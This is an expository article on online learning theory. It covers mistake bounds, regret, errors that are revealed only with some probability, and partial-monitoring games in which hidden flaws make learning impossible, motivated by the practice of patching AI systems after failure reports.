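# Randomly missed errors and errors that never surface in online learning

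## Mistakes, regret and feedback

Online learning is the part of machine-learning theory that deals with learners that have no separate training period. Such a learner makes a prediction, gets some information about how it turned out, adjusts, and predicts again for as long as cases keep arriving. Some real systems, such as driving systems and chatbots, are also repaired while they are in use. Users run into some of the failures, engineers notice and correct some of those, and the corrected version goes back into use. The theory bears on whether repeating this process eventually eliminates the failures or leaves some of them permanently.

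Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, describe this loop of release, feedback and repair as a common way to maintain AI systems. They state its underlying assumption as "Errors are finite and will all eventually emerge," and doubt that this holds for systems with open-ended uses. Online learning is a simple enough setting to work out what the loop needs to succeed.

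### Rounds, losses and feedback

The basic protocol, as given in Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), runs in rounds. In each round, a case arrives, the learner answers yes or no, and then the learner hears whether the answer was correct. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon. The protocol doesn't restrict where the cases come from. They may follow a pattern, or an adversary may pick them to do as much damage as possible, so a guarantee must hold for every sequence of cases, not just typical ones.

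Littlestone's protocol combines loss and feedback, which need to be kept separate. The loss is the harm an action does in a round, whether or not anyone sees it. The feedback is what the learner sees afterwards. For example, if a spam filter lets a junk email through, the loss is a small annoyance, and the filter gets feedback when the user finds the email in the inbox and marks it. If the filter blocks a job offer, the loss is much larger, but the filter gets no feedback because, as *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) points out, users don't usually see what lands in the spam folder. The filter then can't distinguish a blocked job offer from a blocked advertisement.

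*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a repeated decision with separate tables for losses and feedback signals. Each table has a row for every action and a column for every outcome. The learner has both tables in advance, but in each round it receives only the signal. Full feedback is the special case in which the signal always identifies the outcome. The results in the rest of this section assume full feedback. In the filter example, this would mean that the user checks both folders every evening and corrects every error.

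### Counting mistakes

Suppose the filter gives each email a junk score from 1 to 1,023 and blocks everything at or above some cut-off. The cut-off can be any whole number from 1 (block everything) to 1,024 (block nothing), so there are 1,024 candidate rules. One of them matches the user's judgement perfectly, and the filter has to learn which.

The halving algorithm keeps a list of all the rules that agree with everything seen so far, and answers each new case with the majority of the list. Say the first email scores 512. Of the 1,024 rules, 512 would block it and 512 would let it through, and the filter breaks the tie by letting it through. The user marks it as junk. Every rule with a cut-off above 512 was wrong, so the filter removes those rules, leaving 512. If the next email scores 256 and the filter is wrong again, 256 rules remain.

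The filter follows the majority of the rules on its list, so whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of those rules were wrong and are removed. The correct rule is never removed, so a list of 1,024 rules can be halved at most ten times before only that rule is left. The filter therefore makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes, however many emails it handles.

Ten is a mistake bound, written M, which is the largest number of mistakes a learner can make on any sequence that fits its assumptions when every mistake is revealed. The algorithm can be too slow to use when the list of rules is long, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of the list's length. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

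Two classes with the same number of rules can lead to different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a filter is built on the assumption that exactly one of 1,024 senders is a spammer. It also starts with 1,024 candidate rules, but it makes at most one mistake, because it lets everything through until the user complains, and the complaint identifies the spammer. The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force the learner to make. It is defined using a tree of cases in which each yes or no answer leads to another case. A class of rules fills the tree to depth d if, for every path of d answers from the top, some rule in the class gives all of those answers. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which such a tree exists. It is 10 for the cut-off rules and 1 for the single spammer.

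An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes on any deterministic learner, meaning one that makes no random choices. The adversary presents the case at the top of the tree, declares the learner's answer wrong, and moves down the matching branch. After d rounds the learner has made d mistakes, and some rule still fits everything the adversary said.

Littlestone also showed that an adversary can force no more than d mistakes, by changing one detail of halving. For each new case, his algorithm splits the list into the rules that answer yes and the rules that answer no, then follows the part with the larger dimension instead of the part with more rules. The two parts cannot both have the full dimension d, since joining their trees under the new case would then give a tree of depth d + 1. So each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in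 *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, stress that a quantity of this kind rarely gives the best bound exactly and not just up to a constant. For a finite class, the dimension is never more than log₂ of the number of rules, as *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) restates in a proof. Randomizing the predictions helps only to a limited extent. By the formula of Filmus and colleagues, it can lower the expected number of mistakes on the cut-off rules from 10 to 5.

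A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them, which matters for anything safety-critical. In Littlestone's example, an adversary repeats one easy case for as long as it likes before moving on to cases the learner can't yet handle. A filter with a mistake bound of ten may therefore run for a year without error and still make all ten mistakes later.

Halving, as described so far, could also shorten its list after correct answers, but it doesn't need to. A conservative learner changes only when it is shown a mistake, and Kanade proves in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, that this restriction does not increase the worst-case mistake bound. For any learner with mistake bound M, we can run a copy that processes only the rounds on which it errs. Those rounds form a legitimate sequence on which the copy errs every time, so there can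 be at most M of them.

### Regret

All of this assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, but usually none is. People change their minds about what counts as junk, and some emails are borderline, so no fixed cut-off gets everything right and no learner can be guaranteed to make only a finite number of mistakes. The learner is then judged by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed action or rule in hindsight. If the filter misjudges 25,000 of a million emails, and the best single cut-off would have misjudged 20,000, the regret is 5,000.

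Worst-case regret is the largest regret that any sequence of outcomes can cause a given learner. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the learner does about as well as the best fixed rule. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls such a learner "no-regret", a slight exaggeration because the total may keep rising forever. If regret grows in proportion to T, it is linear, and the average never shrinks to zero. The table gives the arithmetic, with constants chosen only for illustration.

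| Growth of regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round | Average per round after 100,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at 10 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | about 0.002 |
| T/10 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The top row is the mistake bound for the cut-off rules, because regret equals the number of mistakes when the best rule never errs. In the bottom row, a hundred times more experience brings no improvement.

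Full feedback alone does not guarantee sublinear regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a two-line proof that every deterministic learner fails in the worst case. If the filter is deterministic, the adversary can work out in advance what it will do with each email and make the opposite the correct answer. The filter is then wrong on all one million emails. Either "block everything" or "block nothing" must have been right at least half the time, so the filter's regret is at least 500,000.

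Randomizing solves this. The exponential-weights algorithm gives every rule a weight, raises the weight by a small factor each time the rule would have been right, and picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. For k rules and T rounds, Hartline's bound on the expected regret is 2√(T ln k). With 1,024 rules and a million emails, that is about 5,270 more mistakes than the best rule makes, or roughly half a per cent of the emails. To achieve this, the algorithm raises a rule's weight by about a quarter of one per cent for each correct answer. The guarantee was ten mistakes when some rule was assumed to be perfect, so dropping that assumption raises it to several thousand above the best rule. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2021) gives the best possible regret in both cases for a class of Littlestone dimension d. It is exactly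 d if some rule never errs, and otherwise of order √(dT), up to a logarithmic factor.

Regret is a relative measure, so a filter with low regret can still do a lot of harm. If every available cut-off blocks one job offer a week, a filter with zero regret does too. The statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the idea in 1951, disliked the name "regret" because it invited "such misinterpretation as that the loss necessarily becomes known" (quoted in Orabona's historical notes). An analyst can define a spam filter's regret even if nobody ever opens the spam folder.

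### Patching as online learning

The repair loop fits this model quite closely. Each use of the system is a round, and the learner is the system together with the engineers who maintain it. A failure is a mistake, a report of the failure is feedback, and a patch rules out the versions of the system that would fail in the same way. If the engineers change the system only after a failure report, the learner is conservative.

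Littlestone's results suggest that such a team can learn from its failures alone, even though they are a skewed sample, at least in the idealized case. He compared online learners with learners that propose a complete rule, receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong, and see no other data. Any online learner with mistake bound M can be converted into one that finds the correct rule with at most M + 1 proposals, and the conversion also works in reverse. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, uses the same scheme. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a checker searches for an input on which it fails. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the checker need not be able to certify that a program is correct. Most people who test AI systems are in the same position, since they can exhibit failures but can't prove that none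 are left.

The number of failures in the loop depends on how many scenarios each patch fixes. Chang and colleagues analyse a simple model in which a system starts with a fixed number of scenarios that it can't handle, and each round draws one of them at random. If there are 1,000 scenarios and every patch works but fixes only the scenario at hand, the team sees exactly 1,000 failures, and the formula gives an average of about 7,490 rounds before the last one is fixed. The final scenario alone takes an average of 1,000 rounds to turn up. If the scenarios instead fall into 50 groups with common causes, and a patch aimed at the cause fixes the whole group but works only half the time, the expected total drops to about 450 rounds and 100 failures. In terms of mistake bounds, patching the cause amounts to learning a rule instead of memorizing cases.

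Retraining a model to fix one failure can bring back another, whereas a rule removed from the list in the halving algorithm never returns. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an engineering procedure for repeated failure analysis and repair, and acknowledges that the procedure does not guarantee convergence in general. In its driving example, the first version of the system braked needlessly and missed child pedestrians, and adapting the model alone could shift the failures instead of eliminating them. The mistake bound also assumes that one of the candidate rules is correct, which nobody can check for a large AI system.

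Even a team with perfect patches and a correct rule within reach depends on every mistake being revealed. Vejendla (2025) states this condition in *Teaching by Failure*. His method has a language model attempt a batch of problems, uses a verifier to pick out the wrong answers, trains the model on those, and repeats. He explains its efficiency by analogy with mistake bounds. The condition holds for integer addition because a computer can check every sum. No perfect verifier exists for classifying news articles, so Vejendla uses a rule of thumb that flags an article if it is among the longest quarter and the model gives the right label a probability below one half. When he checked 200 flagged articles by hand, the model had got 178 of them wrong. This check measured how many flags were real errors, but not how many errors went unflagged. The rule cannot flag errors on articles outside the longest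 quarter, so the model never trains on them.

The halving proof fails when a mistake goes unreported, because the learner then removes no hypotheses from its list. The effect depends on why the report is missing. If errors are missed at random, the learner mainly makes more mistakes, but if no feedback can reveal them, regret may grow linearly whatever the learner does.

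## Errors revealed with a fixed probability

The number of extra mistakes is easy to bound if each mistake is revealed with the same probability p, called the detection probability, regardless of whether earlier mistakes were revealed. With the spam filter, the user might roll a ten-sided die after each email and check the filter's decision only on a ten, so p = 0.1. A conservative learner still converges, and if its mistake bound is M, it makes at most M/p mistakes on average.

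### The M/p bound

The proof counts the reported mistakes first and then the unreported ones between them. Removing all other rounds from the full record leaves only the reported mistakes. A conservative learner changed nothing in the removed rounds, so it would also err on every round of the shortened record. The perfect rule still fits the shortened record, so the mistake bound limits that record to M rounds.

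Let w be the average number of mistakes up to and including the next reported one. The learner makes one mistake, and with probability 1 − p nobody reports it and the wait starts again. So w = 1 + (1 − p)w, which gives w = 1/p. There are at most M such waits, so the average total is at most M/p. After the M-th report the learner makes no more mistakes, because any further mistake could be reported and would then be number M + 1 on the shortened record, which can contain at most M.

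The same result follows from a shorter calculation. In every round, the probability of a reported mistake is p times the probability of a mistake, so over all rounds the expected number of reports is p times the expected number of mistakes. The number of reports never exceeds M, so the expected number of mistakes is at most M/p. This argument also covers an adversary who picks each case after seeing which earlier mistakes surfaced, as long as the adversary can't predict the next roll of the die.

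Suppose the filter must find the right cut-off among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidates, so halving has a mistake bound of M = 20. With p = 0.1, it makes at most 200 mistakes on average. If an adversary forces all 20 corrections, the total number of mistakes is the sum of 20 independent waits, with a standard deviation of √(M(1 − p))/p, or about 42. The chance of more than 300 mistakes is then about 2 per cent. With p = 0.001, the average rises to 20,000 and the standard deviation to about 4,470. The user still reports only 20 mistakes and misses the other 19,980 or so. None of these figures depends on the number of emails, so the filter eventually stops making mistakes even when the user misses 999 of every 1,000.

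If each error is revealed with probability p, the learner's mistake bound grows by a factor of 1/p, so halving the original bound helps as much as doubling p. *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (Blum, 1998) describes several algorithms that are already conservative. Suppose an email is junk if it contains at least one of three trigger words, out of a vocabulary of 1,024. The simplest learner starts by treating every word as a trigger, then strikes off the words in any good email it wrongly blocks. It can make up to 1,024 mistakes. Winnow keeps a weight for each word, and after a mistake it doubles or halves the weights of the words in that email. For r trigger words among n, it makes at most 2 + 3r(1 + log₂ n) mistakes, which is 101 here. With p = 0.1, the two bounds become 10,240 and 1,010.

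### Why the factor 1/p is unavoidable

The adversary that uses a tree of cases to force M mistakes under full feedback can now repeat each case until somebody reports the error. A deterministic conservative learner gives the same wrong answer each time, so it makes 1/p mistakes on average before the report arrives and the adversary moves down the tree. With a tree of depth M, the average total is exactly M/p.

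A learner might instead change its answer after a long time without a report, but this saves at most half of the mistakes. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin to decide the correct answer to each case, then repeats the case a very large number of times. Until a report arrives, a deterministic learner's answers follow a fixed plan, which must contain a very large number of yeses or noes. With probability one half, that frequent answer is wrong, and the learner makes about 1/p mistakes before a report corrects it. The expected number of mistakes is therefore about 1/(2p) per case and M/(2p) in total. Randomizing doesn't help, since a randomized learner just picks one of these plans at random.

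In *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, Helmbold and Panizza (1997) studied learners that can ask for the correct answer (the label) after a round, a problem known as label-efficient prediction. Their adversary chooses a question to which one of the remaining rules answers yes and all the others answer no, and repeats it until the learner asks for the label. If the learner is certain to ask eventually, the correct answer is no, and the request eliminates just one rule. If the learner might never ask, the correct answer is yes, and the expected number of mistakes has no limit. A learner with a bounded expected number of mistakes must therefore be prepared to make nearly as many requests as there are rules.

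Helmbold and Panizza's simplest algorithm follows the majority of the remaining N rules and, whenever those rules disagree, requests the answer with probability p. It makes at most (log₂ N)/p − log₂ N mistakes on average. This is the M/p bound for halving, minus the mistakes the learner catches, which they don't count because the correct answer arrives in time to act on it. They also proved that if a learner follows the majority and makes at most L requests on average over T rounds, where L is no more than N/3, an adversary can force at least 2T/(9L) mistakes.

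If the number of checks stays fixed while use grows, the bounds on uncaught mistakes grow too. With 1,048,576 rules and 1,000 checks spread at random over a million emails, the algorithm makes at most 19,980 uncaught mistakes on average, and an adversary can force at least 222. With ten million emails and the same 1,000 checks, both figures are about ten times larger, because the detection probability p drops from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. The guarantee of a finite total applies only when p stays fixed, which requires the number of checks to grow in proportion to the number of emails.

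### Regret when no rule is perfect

If no rule is perfect, the learner can't discard a rule after one mistake, so it has to estimate how often each rule errs. Suppose the user reveals the correct answer with probability p in every round, whether or not the filter got it right. The learner can then score all N rules in the rounds where it sees the answer. It records each rule's loss divided by p in those rounds and zero in all others. With p = 0.1, an observed mistake counts as ten.

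Inverse-probability weighting records a rule's true loss ℓ as ℓ/p when the loss is revealed, which happens with probability p, and as zero otherwise. The expected record is p × (ℓ/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = ℓ, so the estimate is unbiased, although individual entries can be far from ℓ.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, derive the regret by feeding these estimates to the exponential-weights algorithm. Every rule starts with weight 1, and its weight after any number of rounds is e^(−ηS), where S is its estimated total loss so far and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, W, from both sides:

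- W starts at N and can never fall below the weight of the best rule. Over the whole run, ln W therefore falls by at most ln N plus η times the best rule's estimated loss.
- In each round, ln W falls by at least η times the learner's estimated loss, minus η²/2 times the average squared estimate, where the average uses the learner's own probabilities. A squared estimate is at most 1/p² and is non-zero only with probability p, so its expected value is at most 1/p.

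Adding up T rounds, taking expectations and comparing the two sides gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/(2p).

Setting η = √(2p ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(2T ln N / p). The table compares this bound with the M/p bound for 1,048,576 rules and a million emails.

| Detection probability | Expected mistakes if some rule is perfect, at most | Expected regret if no rule is perfect, at most |
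|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 5,270 |
| 0.1 | 200 | about 16,700 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | about 52,700 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | about 166,500 |

Regret is much higher than the mistake bound when p = 1, but it grows only with 1/√p as p falls. The learner observes about m = pT rounds, and its average regret per round is at most √(2 ln N / m), the same bound as for a problem with only m rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also give a sharper bound for when the best rule's total loss is small. When that loss is zero, the bound is of order ln(NT)/p, so it grows with 1/p like the mistake bound, apart from a logarithm of T.

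Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, analysed this problem for a learner that may request m answers in T rounds. The bounds, as the textbook states them, are these:

- Expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m), where m is the expected number of requests.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, a slightly more cautious version makes no more than m requests, and its regret never exceeds 2T√(ln N / m) + 6T√(ln(4N/δ) / m).
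- No learner can guarantee expected regret below 0.14 T/√m, even with two actions. For N actions, where N is a power of 2 and m is not too small, the limit is cT√(log₂ N / m), with c a little above 0.038.

For the million emails with 100,000 requests, the expected regret is at most about 16,700. The bound that holds with 99 per cent probability is much weaker, about 108,000, and the lower bound is about 540. These bounds have loose constants but the right dependence on m. *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2010) removed a remaining logarithmic gap, so the best expected regret is of order T√(ln N / m), even against an adversary who reacts to the learner's past choices.

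That rate is for the worst case, and regret can be lower when conditions are steadier. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) replaces one factor of T under the square root with a measure of how much the best rule's losses vary over time. When both that variation and the number of requests are about √T, the regret falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T, ignoring logarithms.

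### Marked and silent misses

The two arguments require different kinds of feedback. After a marked miss, the learner knows that nobody checked the round, whereas a silent miss looks exactly like a correct round. A user who opens the spam folder on some days and logs each visit produces marked misses. Misses are silent when a user complains about some errors and ignores others, as is probably the case with most failure reports from the public.

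The M/p proof applies unchanged to silent misses. A conservative learner doesn't update after silence, so it doesn't have to distinguish a missed error from a correct prediction. The algorithm doesn't use p either, although the bound depends on it.

A filter that learns from apparent successes can discard the correct rule. Suppose the right cut-off is 300, and the filter lets through a junk email that scores 512. The user misses it. If the filter takes the silence as confirmation, it removes every rule that would have blocked the email, including the correct one, and keeps only rules with cut-offs above 512. When the user later complains about a junk email that scores 400, the complaint contradicts every remaining rule. A conservative filter would still have the correct rule and would only have lost the chance to learn from the first email.

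The weighting argument is more demanding. If misses are marked, the learner doesn't need to know p as long as it is constant, because dividing by the wrong number changes all the estimates by the same factor, which only changes the learning speed. If misses are silent, the learner has to decide how much credit to give its own answer after silence. The estimated chance that the answer was wrong is 1/p after a complaint and zero after silence, and a rule that gave the opposite answer gets one minus this estimate as its loss. Both estimates are unbiased if p is correct, and the regret is again of order √(T ln N / p). If p is wrong, the learner gives complaints the wrong weight relative to silence.

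For example, suppose that 60 per cent of the emails with a certain score are junk, the filter lets them through, and the user reports one error in ten. The user then reports 6 per cent of these emails. A filter that uses p = 0.5 estimates that only 12 per cent are junk and keeps letting them through. It errs on 60 per cent of them, whereas blocking them would err on 40 per cent, so its regret grows by 0.2 per email. With the correct p = 0.1, it would have estimated 60 per cent and started blocking them.

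Some unknown error rates do less damage. Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, studied feedback that reports a loss for every rule, with each loss flipped between right and wrong with a constant probability of (1 − ε)/2. The best regret is of order √(T ln N)/ε, whether or not the learner knows ε. Flipping all the losses at the same rate shrinks the differences between the rules but preserves their order, so the learner can use the raw reports. Silent misses hide only the filter's mistakes, so they favour whatever the filter is already doing. A learner that deliberately tried both answers could compare the complaint rates and manage without p, but only if users noticed both kinds of error equally often, which they don't with a spam folder.

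To estimate p from experience, the learner also needs misses to be marked. Ghari and Shen (2021), in *Online Learning with Uncertain Feedback Graphs*, consider a learner that sees each loss only with some probability. When it doesn't know these probabilities, it tries every rule a set number of times at the start and counts how often an observation arrives. This count would fail if misses were silent, because the learner couldn't tell a missing observation from a good result. In a related model, Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, prove that a learnable problem can become unlearnable when the learner isn't told which losses it could have observed.

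Seeing a correct answer doesn't always tell the learner whether its own answer was wrong. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies questions with several right answers and distinguishes learners that see one right answer from learners that are also told whether their own was acceptable. It defines a different mistake bound for each. A conservative learner that sees only a different right answer can't tell whether it was wrong, so the M/p argument doesn't apply.

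### Unequal and shrinking probabilities

Some errors are easier to notice than others. If errors of type i are detected with probability pᵢ and need at most Mᵢ corrections, the shorter calculation applies to each type separately, and the bound becomes the sum of Mᵢ/pᵢ. For example, suppose a spam filter needs up to 15 corrections for junk it lets through, which the user notices half the time, and up to 5 for good email it blocks, which the user notices one time in a hundred. The bound is 15/0.5 + 5/0.01 = 530 mistakes. Blocked good emails account for 500 of these, although three quarters of the user's reports would be about junk. If nobody knows how the 20 corrections divide between the two types, the safe bound is 20/0.01 = 2,000.

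Unequal probabilities of seeing errors do no harm when the errors least likely to be seen are also the most informative. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show this for the Perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted features and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. The learner requests the correct answer with probability c/(c + |total|), where c is a constant, so it rarely checks the answers it is most confident about. With c = ½ and a total of 4.5, it checks one time in ten. With c well chosen, the bound on expected mistakes is the same as if it had checked every answer. A confident mistake, once seen, moves the classifier further towards the correct rule, which exactly compensates for the lower chance of seeing it. This result depends on the learner setting the probabilities itself, and it may not hold when errors are revealed only if a user notices them.

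Resler and Mansour also let the reliability of the feedback vary at random from round to round. Regret is much higher if an adversary can exploit this variation. A learner that can see how reliable each round is can ignore the worst rounds, and its regret is of order T^(2/3), but if it can't see this, regret grows in proportion to T. In their lower-bound construction for visible reliability, the adversary makes all rules equally good when the feedback is clear and makes one rule better only when the feedback is poor.

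Detection may also get harder over time. Repairs remove the conspicuous errors first, and optimisation can make the remaining ones less noticeable. It isn't enough that every mistake keeps some chance of coming to light. Suppose the k-th mistake surfaces with probability 1/k², so that the first certainly surfaces, the second has a chance of one in four, and the third one in nine. The probability that none of the mistakes from the second to the n-th surfaces is

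(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n).

Each factor equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so nearly all the terms cancel, and the product approaches one half as n grows. The learner therefore never gets a second correction with probability one half. If it needs one, an adversary can repeat the same case forever, and the expected number of mistakes is at least T/2. Regret is then linear, even though a perfect rule exists and every mistake could have been detected.

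If the detection probability declines more slowly, to 1/k for the k-th mistake, another correction always comes eventually, because the chance that none of the mistakes from the (j+1)-th to the n-th surfaces is j/n, which tends to zero as n grows. But half the time, the learner must at least double its total number of mistakes before the next correction. After n mistakes, the expected number of corrections is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58. A million mistakes bring about 14 corrections on average, and it takes about 272 million to bring the average to 20. The number of mistakes needed to average M corrections grows exponentially in M. Corrections eventually stop under the faster decline because its detection probabilities add up to a finite number, while here the sum is infinite.

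The average reporting rate can also stay constant when mistakes don't each have an independent chance of being reported. Suppose a thousand users each have their own filter with a mistake bound of 20, and that a hundred of them report every error while the rest never report any. One user in ten reports errors, as in the example with p = 0.1. The hundred users' filters make at most 20 mistakes each, but the other nine hundred filters never improve, so the M/p bound of 200 mistakes per filter doesn't apply. If all the users instead share one filter and the same idea of junk, and each email goes to a user picked at random, each mistake again has an independent chance of being reported, and the filter makes at most 200 mistakes on average. This requires every kind of error to reach some of the hundred users who report. If none of them ever receives a job offer, the filter can go on blocking job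 offers indefinitely.

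## Errors that no feedback reveals

When the detection probability is zero, the M/p bound becomes infinite, but a different algorithm might still learn without the missing reports. For example, a shopkeeper never sees how much more each customer would have paid, but can still find the best price by trying several. Partial monitoring, the framework with separate tables for losses and feedback, gives an exact test for whether this kind of inference can work. If a game fails the test and no single action is always best, every learner has linear regret in the worst case, and the game is called hopeless.

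### A game with a hidden flaw

A partial-monitoring game is finite if it has finitely many actions and outcomes. Its losses and feedback can then be written as two matrices, L and H. When the learner takes action a and the outcome is o, its loss is L(a, o) and it sees the signal H(a, o). The learner knows both matrices, so it only has to learn about the outcomes.

Suppose a software company produces one update per round and either releases or withholds it. The update may be safe, have a visible flaw, such as a crash at start-up, or have a hidden flaw, such as slowly corrupting old files that nobody checks.

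| | Safe | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from releasing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from withholding | c | 0 | 0 |
| Signal after releasing | quiet | alarm | quiet |
| Signal after withholding | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Withholding a safe update incurs a loss of c, which is 0.25 in all the figures below. If a share f of the updates has flaws, the average loss per round is f when the company releases everything and c(1 − f) when it withholds everything. These are equal at f = c/(1 + c), or 20 per cent. The company therefore needs to know whether more than a fifth of its updates have flaws, and hidden flaws count as much as visible ones.

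### Signal matrices and global observability

The signal matrix of an action shows which outcomes produce which signals. It has a row for each signal and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where the outcome produces the signal and a 0 elsewhere. With the outcomes in the order safe, visible flaw, hidden flaw, the rows are:

- Release: (1, 0, 1) for quiet and (0, 1, 0) for an alarm.
- Withhold: (1, 1, 1) for nothing.

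Multiplying a signal matrix by the frequencies of the outcomes, q = (q₁, q₂, q₃), gives the frequencies of the signals. After a release, the company sees an alarm with frequency q₂ and quiet with frequency q₁ + q₃. More data gives more precise estimates of these two frequencies, but it never separates q₁ from q₃. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that an action helps to distinguish two sets of outcome frequencies only to the extent that its signal frequencies differ between them.

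The learner doesn't always need the full outcome frequencies, because it only has to know which action is better. Global observability is the condition that the loss difference between any two actions can be estimated from the feedback of all actions together. In symbols, for any actions a and b there must be a score v(k, σ) for every action k and signal σ, such that

Σₖ v(k, H(k, o)) = L(a, o) − L(b, o) for every outcome o.

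For every outcome, the scores of the signals that all the actions would have produced must add up to the loss difference. Equivalently, the loss difference, written as a vector with one entry per outcome, must lie in the span of the rows of all the signal matrices. A learner with such scores can estimate the loss difference by inverse-probability weighting. It plays action k with probability Pₖ and records v(k, σ)/Pₖ, whose expected value is the loss difference.

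In the release game, the loss of releasing minus the loss of withholding is (−c, 1, 1). Let x be the score for quiet, y the score for an alarm and z the score for the empty signal after withholding. The totals for the three outcomes are then

(x + z, y + z, x + z).

The first and third totals are always equal, but the required values are −c and 1, so no choice of scores works and the game isn't globally observable. If hidden flaws also set off the alarm, the totals would be (x + z, y + z, y + z), and the scores x = −c, y = 1 and z = 0 would give the required values.

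### Two worlds with the same record

We can prove linear regret in the release game by comparing a world where every update is safe with one where every update has a hidden flaw. In both worlds, the company sees quiet after every release and nothing after every withheld update. Its expected number of releases, R, is therefore the same in both worlds, whatever algorithm it uses, including a randomized one.

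In the all-safe world, the best fixed action is to release everything, which costs nothing. The company withholds T − R updates on average, so its expected regret is c(T − R). In the all-hidden-flaw world, the best fixed action is to withhold everything, which again costs nothing, and the company's expected regret is R. Raising R lowers the regret in one world and increases it in the other. The larger of the two is smallest when c(T − R) = R, which gives R = cT/(1 + c). Hence

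worst-case regret ≥ cT/(1 + c).

With c = 0.25, this is 0.2T, or 200,000 over a million updates. The company can achieve exactly this by releasing each update with probability 0.2 and ignoring all feedback. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 on a safe update and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on a flawed one. No algorithm, including those that use feedback, has a better worst-case guarantee.

The bound drops to zero when c = 0, because the company can then withhold everything without loss. The loss difference (0, 1, 1) still fails the test for global observability, but this no longer matters, because the company doesn't need evidence to choose between the actions. Hidden flaws cause linear regret only when c is positive. With c = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0099T, which is small but still grows linearly with T.

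Reports of visible flaws don't necessarily help. Suppose that in both worlds each update has a visible flaw with probability 10 per cent. The remaining updates are all safe in one world and all have hidden flaws in the other. The company soon learns the rate of visible flaws, but its worst-case regret is still at least 0.11T. Not knowing which world it is in does harm only when the answer could change its decision. If visible flaws affect more than 20 per cent of updates, for example, withholding is better in both worlds.

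Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, proved that something similar happens in every finite game that fails the test. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2000), a technical report with the same title, gives the full argument. It starts from outcome frequencies at which two actions are equally good. If the difference in the actions' losses lies outside the span, some shift in the frequencies changes that difference without changing any signal. A small shift in one direction makes one action better, and a small shift in the other direction makes the other action better. In the release game, the actions tie when 80 per cent of updates are safe and 20 per cent have hidden flaws, and the invisible shift replaces safe updates with ones that have hidden flaws, or the reverse.

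*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) applies the same argument to feedback graphs, in which each action reveals the losses of certain actions. If no action ever reveals the loss of action i, that loss can be 0 in every round or 1 in every round without affecting what the learner sees. Another action has loss ½ in both cases, so i is the best choice in the first case and a bad one in the second, and the learner's regret is at least T/4 in one of them. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a similar pair of cases, in which the preference labels are coin flips whichever action is better.

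### A game that shows most outcomes

A game can be hopeless even if the learner usually sees exactly what happened. Bartók and colleagues give this example with two actions and six outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Loss of action 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Signal after action 1 | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ | ∗ | ∗ |
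| Signal after action 2 | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | β₄ | ∗ | ∗ |

The learner can identify outcomes 1 to 4 from the signals but can't tell outcome 5 from outcome 6, so every vector in the span has equal fifth and sixth entries. The loss of action 2 minus the loss of action 1 is (5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5). Its last two entries differ, so it is outside the span and the game is not globally observable.

A learner can identify an unseen error as harmful and still fail because it can't determine how harmful the error is. Action 2 is better for both outcome 5 and outcome 6, but the size of its advantage matters when the learner weighs these rounds against others. Suppose that in each round outcome 1 occurs with probability 4/9 and a starred outcome with probability 5/9. If the starred outcome is always 5, action 1 is better by 5/9 per round on average. If it is always 6, action 2 is better by 5/9. The learner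 can't distinguish these cases, so its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least 5T/18.

### Rare reports and no reports

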